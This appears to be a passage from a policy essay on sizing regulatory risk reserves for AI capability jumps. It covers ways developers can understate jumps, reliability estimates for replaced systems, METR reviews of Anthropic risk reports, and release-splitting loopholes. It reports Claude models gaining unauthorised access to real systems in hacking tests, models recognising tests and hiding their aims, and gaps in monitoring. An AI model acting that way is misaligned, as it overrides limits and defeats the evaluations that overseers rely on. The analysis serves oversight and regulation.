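The simplest way to make a jump look small is to choose easy tests. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a widely used exam, rose from 86.4% for GPT-4 to 88.7% for GPT-4o and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. A score much above 93% is impossible without cheating, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. The formula for the index shows the same effect. On a test with a difficulty of 0, models with capabilities of 3 and 6 units score 95% and 99.8%, which looks like a minor improvement. On a test with a difficulty of 5, they score 12% and 73%. Item response theory is meant to correct for this, but near the ceiling it needs very precise scores. If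 a few faulty questions lowered the stronger model's score on the easy test to 99%, its estimated capability would fall from 6 units to 4.6, and almost half the jump would disappear.

A developer can also try less hard to bring out the new model's abilities, by allowing it fewer attempts, less computing or fewer tools. A test run with so little effort would have missed Mythos Preview's attacks on encryption methods. Developers may also test models differently without intending to deceive. When Anthropic compared its models with OpenAI's, it tested its own at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at the settings available to the public. If a developer tested its old model at its best internal settings and its new model at the public ones, the measured jump would be smaller even though every score was accurate.

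The measured size of a jump also depends on how the developer analyzes the data. Anthropic calculated how much faster its models had improved around the time of Mythos Preview. The rate of improvement was 1.86 times the earlier rate if the faster period begins with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times if it begins with Opus 4.6. Anthropic published both figures, but a developer that wanted a smaller reserve could publish only the lower one.

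Kaplan's point about the cost of faking an index holds only if customers and regulators see the same score. Otherwise a developer could advertise its best result and report a weaker one to regulators. A regulator could require the developer to use the highest score it has given to anyone, including investors, and to test the old and new models with the same tools and budget. The regulator could also choose some of the tests itself after the developer finishes training, and leave out any on which the old model already scored near the maximum.

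None of this works unless outsiders can access the model. Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors who can read the training code and data, and who can give a model extra training to recover abilities that its developer has hidden. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to that of employees, who would test the strongest internal models before release. These evaluators are in the best position to measure a jump, but they need protection from losing their access if they report a large one. They should also report the jump as a range. If the range is 5 to 9 points and a higher class starts at 8, the regulator should apply the higher class until better tests show which class is correct, because the developer, unlike the public, can pay for those tests.

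## Frontier releases and incremental releases

A regulator that can only sort capability jumps roughly by size could still set two reserves. Frontier releases, which are significantly more capable than any model assessed before them, would need the larger reserve, and incremental releases would need the smaller one. The best argument for this is that existing safety evidence is less applicable after a jump, because the developer's old test results and incident records come from a less capable model.

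### Replacing a system with a better one

Nuclear engineers have a similar problem when they replace the software that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. The old software may have worked for years, and the new software is supposed to be better. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how much of the old software's record engineers can claim for the new software.

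Let p be the probability that the old system fails when needed, and c the engineers' confidence that the new one is no worse. The most cautious estimate of the new system's probability of failure is then

1 − c(1 − p).

If the old system's probability of failure (p) is 0.001 and engineers are 90% confident (c) that the new system is no worse, the estimate for the new system is about 0.1, a hundred times the old system's figure. Almost all of it comes from the 10% chance that the new system is worse, because the most cautious assumption is that a worse system fails every time. If c is 100%, the estimate is 0.001, so it can't fall below the old system's figure even if the new system is an improvement.

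A regulator could make a milder assumption about AI. Suppose the last fully assessed model carried 5 units of risk in total (a unit is still 1 in 100,000 per year), and a worse successor would carry 50. A minor update with a 1% chance of being worse has an expected risk of 5.45 units (0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 50), while a frontier model with a 20% chance has an expected risk of 14 units. The possibility of a worse model therefore adds 0.45 units for the minor update and 9 for the frontier model, twenty times as much. The percentages are invented, but with the other figures held constant, the added risk is always proportional to the chance that the new model is worse.

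For a frontier model, 20% may be too low. The engineers in the reactor example have reason to think the replacement is safer, whereas an AI developer usually has reason to think a new model is more dangerous in known ways, since a more capable model is generally better at hacking and biology as well as at useful work.

Littlewood and colleagues also limit when the old record applies. They consider two systems similar enough if the new one does the same job in the same environment, such as the same power plant. Records of similar protection systems in different industries may not be comparable. A minor AI update roughly meets this condition, because customers use it for much the same work as before. But customers will give a frontier model jobs that its predecessor couldn't do, so the predecessor's record has no information about them.

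A developer might instead use the old model's record as a starting estimate of the new model's failure rate, then lower that estimate as the new model passes tests. Littlewood and colleagues proved that this can be too optimistic even if the new system is certain to be no worse. Suppose an old system is equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 10 uses, while its replacement is equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 100. The replacement passes 50 tests, which a system that fails once in 10 uses has only a 0.5% chance of doing. An engineer who starts from the old record will therefore conclude that the replacement is almost certainly perfect, and expect one failure in about 2,000 uses. But any fault in the replacement is rarer and so harder to detect. A system that fails once in 100 uses has a 60% chance of passing all 50 tests, so the right estimate is one failure in about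 265 uses.

In one of the paper's examples, the old system fails about once in 1,000 uses on average and the new one passes 100,000 tests. The cautious estimate is about three times what an engineer would get by starting from the old system's record. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it trained away a model's most obvious bad behaviour and then gave clean test results as much weight as before.

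### Arguments that rest on limited capability

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic relies partly on evidence from earlier models. It claims that experience with them makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones, but acknowledges a limitation of its argument: the relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light, and they worked only from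 the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

An argument from limited capability says that a model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. This can be a good argument, and it carries over to an update that is barely more capable, but it can fail completely after a jump. Suppose a developer puts the risk from sabotage at 2 units because it sees a 2% chance that its model is seriously misaligned, and a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that such a model would cause a catastrophe. If a jump raises the annual chance of catastrophe from a misaligned model to 1 in 100, the risk rises to 20 units, twice the whole target, even though the new model is no more likely to be misaligned. To get back to 2 units without better safeguards, the developer would have to show that the chance of misalignment is only 0.2%. Jurkovic and colleagues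 found that this kind of evidence is lacking.

Limited capability also makes the other evidence more reliable. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, it said it did not believe the model could deceive well enough to invalidate its evidence. A model that deceives better might behave well only because it recognises a test, so its good behaviour would be weaker evidence of safety. One capability jump could therefore weaken several parts of a safety argument at once, including parts that look independent.

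In its policy, Anthropic expects that when a risk of sabotage first becomes plausible, a developer's case may "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk gets harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the developer to add monitoring, restrictions on the model, and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive or sabotage. A large jump in capability could leave little time to collect that evidence.

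METR's reviews of a different risk, that models will automate research, show the same dependence on capability. In May, METR agreed that this risk was very low for Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone, but agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A regulator setting a reserve on the day of release would not have had this later evidence.

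METR had much more access for its next review of this risk, including to a private version of the August report and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. If so, it was getting harder for Anthropic to argue that risk was low because its models' capabilities were limited.

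Some evidence applies better after a capability jump because it concerns safeguards that work separately from the model, such as a filter that blocks questions about pathogens or the locks and passwords that protect the model's weights. A developer can also state in advance how far its evidence applies. According to METR, Anthropic argued in a 2025 pilot report that its assessment of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also covered future models within a specified scope. A regulator could apply the smaller reserve to models within such a scope and the larger one to models outside it. Someone other than the developer would need to check the scope, because a wider one would save the developer money.

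### Rules that already separate releases

Anthropic's July 2026 policy requires an analysis of risks from chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated research when the company publicly releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, including in system cards. For models used only inside the company, the trigger is risk instead of capability. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model's risks from misalignment or automated research "significantly exceed" those of all the models it has already analysed. It also publishes a full risk report every three to six months, regardless of what it has released.

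Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code reduces a developer's duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which has normally passed a full assessment. For example, the developer doesn't need outside evaluators for the risk in question. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on simple capability tests, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen, and know of no change in the model's design, tools or safeguards that would raise the risk. This is a better test than capability alone, because a new tool can disqualify a model even if its scores haven't changed.

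The code also requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. All three uncertainties are probably larger after a capability jump, so a developer that follows the code should use a larger margin for a frontier model. But the code lets developers choose the size of the margin. They also apply it to risks they have already identified, so it mostly covers underrated hazards.

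Older industries make similar comparisons. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simpler approval process for a new medical device that is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. French railway law requires that a change leave the system at least as safe as before. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) lists this idea and "proven-in-use" among those that come up when regulators certify or license critical systems. Littlewood and colleagues were surprised to find that nobody seemed to have defined such claims formally.

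These rules determine how much evidence a developer must provide, but none sets a numerical reserve. A regulator could attach a larger reserve to the same triggers, but would then have to define "significantly", because each borderline case would affect how much risk a developer could accept.

### Splitting a jump into small steps

A developer can avoid a larger reserve by splitting a large increase in effective compute across several releases. Suppose a regulator requires a larger reserve for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the previous release. A developer that multiplies effective compute by 1.5 in each of five releases reaches about 7.6 times the original level (1.5⁵) without triggering the requirement. If the regulator instead measures from the last fully assessed model, effective compute is 3.4 times that model's after three releases and 5.1 times after four,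 so the fourth release requires a larger reserve.

The formula for the reserve also matters. The table shows the final model's reserve under three rules, each starting from 1 unit, if there is no full assessment between the steps.

| Addition to the reserve | One 7.6x release | Five 1.5x steps, each measured from the previous release | Five 1.5x steps, measured from the last fully assessed model |
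|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit for a jump of 4x or more | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 unit per doubling | 3.9 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Half a unit per 100% increase | 4.3 | 1.25 | 4.3 |

Under all three rules, a developer can lower its reserve by splitting a release if the regulator measures from the previous release, but not if it measures from the last fully assessed model. A regulator could keep the previous release as the baseline and sum the additions from all five steps. This works for doublings, because five steps of 0.58 doublings make 2.9, the same as in a single release. It doesn't work for percentages. Five increases of 50% add up to 250%, but the single release is an increase of 659%, so splitting would cut the reserve from 4.3 units to 2.25. The 4x rule would still add nothing, since no step is large enough to count as a jump. Only a logarithmic measure, such as doublings, gives the same total however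 the developer divides the jump.

A novelty score like NASA's has the same weakness if the scorer compares each model with the previous release, because each small step can be scored as a familiar design. Fixed fractions and constant ratios to known risk don't reward splitting, because they don't depend on the size of the jump.

Splitting a capability jump into smaller releases can be legitimate. If the developer fully assesses its model after each step, the baseline moves up each time and every release needs only 1.6 units under the doubling rule. That lower requirement is fair if the developer has found and fixed hazards along the way, which is the purpose of smaller steps. The danger is that a quick check will count as a full assessment. Because Anthropic's baseline includes models that the company has analysed only in a system card, five small releases with a system card each might never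 trigger a separate analysis. The regular risk reports limit this problem because they cover every publicly deployed model. It is harder to avoid a full assessment this way under the EU's code, because the reference model must normally have passed one itself.

The American rule for medical devices permits such chains. If device B is equivalent to A, and C to B, C can enter the market without anyone comparing it with A. Under the French railway rule, doubt accumulates with each change. The rule looks safer because a series of changes that each preserve safety must preserve it overall, but engineers are never certain that a change did no harm. If they are 95% sure about each of five independent changes, they can be only 77% sure that all five did no harm (0.95⁵).

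A time limit also helps against splitting. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its three-month interval between tests with a rule that called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements. A developer that takes a 1.5x step every two months would reach the six-month limit at the third step, before it reached 4x. But time limits can be too short. Anthropic said the three-month interval had forced its teams to test often instead of testing more thoroughly and improving their methods.

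### Small updates and internal use

The strongest case against a larger reserve for frontier releases alone is that a model can become more dangerous without becoming more capable. A developer can connect the same model to a company's payment system, let it work overnight without approval, or offer it free to another 100 million people. None of these changes would affect a capability index. Anthropic's threshold for misalignment depends partly on use. It applies to AI systems that are "highly relied on" and have "extensive access to sensitive assets", so a company could cross it by giving an existing model more responsibility.

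Safeguards can also fail without a capability jump. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic first deployed models with these filters in May 2025 but did not run them on the contractors' chats until April 2026. Suppose a developer estimates the risk from help with biological weapons at 3 units, because its filters stop 90% of a risk that would otherwise be 30. If 5% of use bypasses the filters, the true figure is 4.35 units (0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 30). A larger reserve for capability jumps would not cover the extra 1.35 units unless a jump came at the same time. Anthropic's mistake may have added proportionally less risk, because a company knows more about its contractors than about the public.

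A model can be incremental on one measure and new on another. Opus 4.7 was not a capability jump over Mythos Preview, a stronger model announced nine days earlier. But Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to certain customers, so Opus 4.7 was the most capable Claude model yet available to the general public. The evidence from nine days of limited access to the stronger model can't have been extensive.

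Harm can also begin before release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview heavily for coding, producing data and other internal tasks while the public had no access to it. The August risk report covers another internal model, Model 2, which The Next Web says Anthropic has no plans to sell. A reserve that applied only at release would never apply to Model 2.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the open internet. One case, in January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had not yet released, so a larger reserve that took effect at release would have come too late in that case.

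METR has started to assess this kind of use. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) favoured regular assessments of a whole company over assessing one model when it goes on public sale. Company-wide assessments would cover internal models, and a developer couldn't avoid them by splitting a capability jump across several releases or calling a release minor. But a model introduced just after one assessment might be in use for months before the next, so a regulator would still want large jumps to trigger an assessment.

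These cases support a minimum reserve for every model in use, including internal ones, and an addition for large changes in tools, autonomy or access. A capability jump is still a reason for a larger reserve, because the developer knows less about a frontier model than about a minor update with the same tools and users. The addition for a new tool might be smaller than the one for a capability jump, since a developer can disconnect a tool in minutes if something goes wrong, while a new model may be harder to withdraw because customers already depend on its abilities.

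### Lowering the reserve after release

A developer that has cut known risk to make room for a larger reserve will want the reserve to fall as experience accumulates. Littlewood and colleagues calculated how quickly successful use can lower a cautious estimate. In their example, engineers are 99% sure that the old system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse.

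| Successful uses of the new system | Cautious estimate of its chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.00513 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 |

Ten successes remove most of the estimated chance of failure, because a system that fails most of the time would almost certainly have failed by then. But the estimate can't fall below 0.001, however long the new system works without failing, unless the engineers have some confidence that the old one was perfect. On this reasoning, a regulator could soon stop worrying about gross faults in a frontier model, but couldn't use a clean record to bring the reserve below a level set by the regulator's confidence in the previous model.

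The calculation also assumes that past uses represent future ones. A reactor's protection system responds to much the same conditions every year, but users keep finding new things to do with a frontier model. An attacker may also wait until others have learned how to get around the model's safeguards.

More importantly, each of these successes counts only if the system could have failed on that occasion, and few conversations with a model could lead to a catastrophe. Even if a model had a 1% chance per year of causing one, a hundred times the target in the example, it would have a 99.5% chance of causing none in its first six months. Six months without a catastrophe are therefore almost no evidence that a reserve can be reduced.

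Smaller incidents are more informative. Suppose a hidden hazard has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and the regulator wants to be 95% sure of seeing at least one mild case of it within six months. That requires an average of about three mild cases every six months, or six a year, which is 60,000 for every catastrophe. That ratio is plausible for some kinds of misuse, since many people might try something harmful for each one who succeeds. It is much less plausible for a model that hides its aims until it has a good chance of success.

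The developer also has to notice the mild cases. Anthropic found the January incident only in August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the model also had internet access. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. If the regulator had lowered the reserve in July because nothing seemed to have gone wrong, it would have relied on an incomplete record. Jurkovic and colleagues also concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples missing from the public version of the August report. If a developer notices only half of the mild cases, the hazard has to produce twice as many of them, or 120,000 for every catastrophe.

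NASA's risk from unknown hazards took about 40 flights to halve, and AI developers may not keep a model in service long enough to see a similar decline. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about two months after Opus 4.6. At that pace, a reserve raised for one frontier model would barely have started to fall before the next model required a larger one. A developer that wanted a smaller reserve would have to wait longer between capability jumps.

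Frequent updates create another loophole. Suppose a regulator sets the reserve at 4 units for a frontier model and 2 for an incremental release. A month after a frontier release, the developer changes the model slightly and calls the new version incremental. The reserve falls to 2 units, so the developer can accept 2 more units of known risk, although it has only a month of experience with the new abilities. To prevent this, the regulator could set the reserve for each update at the level that applies at the time to the model it is based on.

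If the reserve falls too slowly, users face unnecessary restrictions for a few months. If it falls by 2 units too early and the developer uses the extra room, the chance of catastrophe over the next six months rises by 1 in 100,000. For a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people, that is an expected 100 deaths. A regulator might accept that risk for a model that speeds up medical research, but not to spare users a few refused requests.

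A bank's capital requirement can rise at once when its latest figures worsen, but it falls only as the 60-day average improves. An AI regulator could similarly raise the reserve as soon as a developer starts using a frontier model internally, then lower the part for underrated hazards when thorough tests of the new model replace ratings carried over from the old one. The part for unlisted hazards should fall more slowly, after searches by people who didn't build the model, because a lack of incidents is such weak evidence of safety. The regulator should be slower still if the developer has published the model's weights, because the developer can't recall the copies to add a safeguard if the regulator turns out to be wrong.
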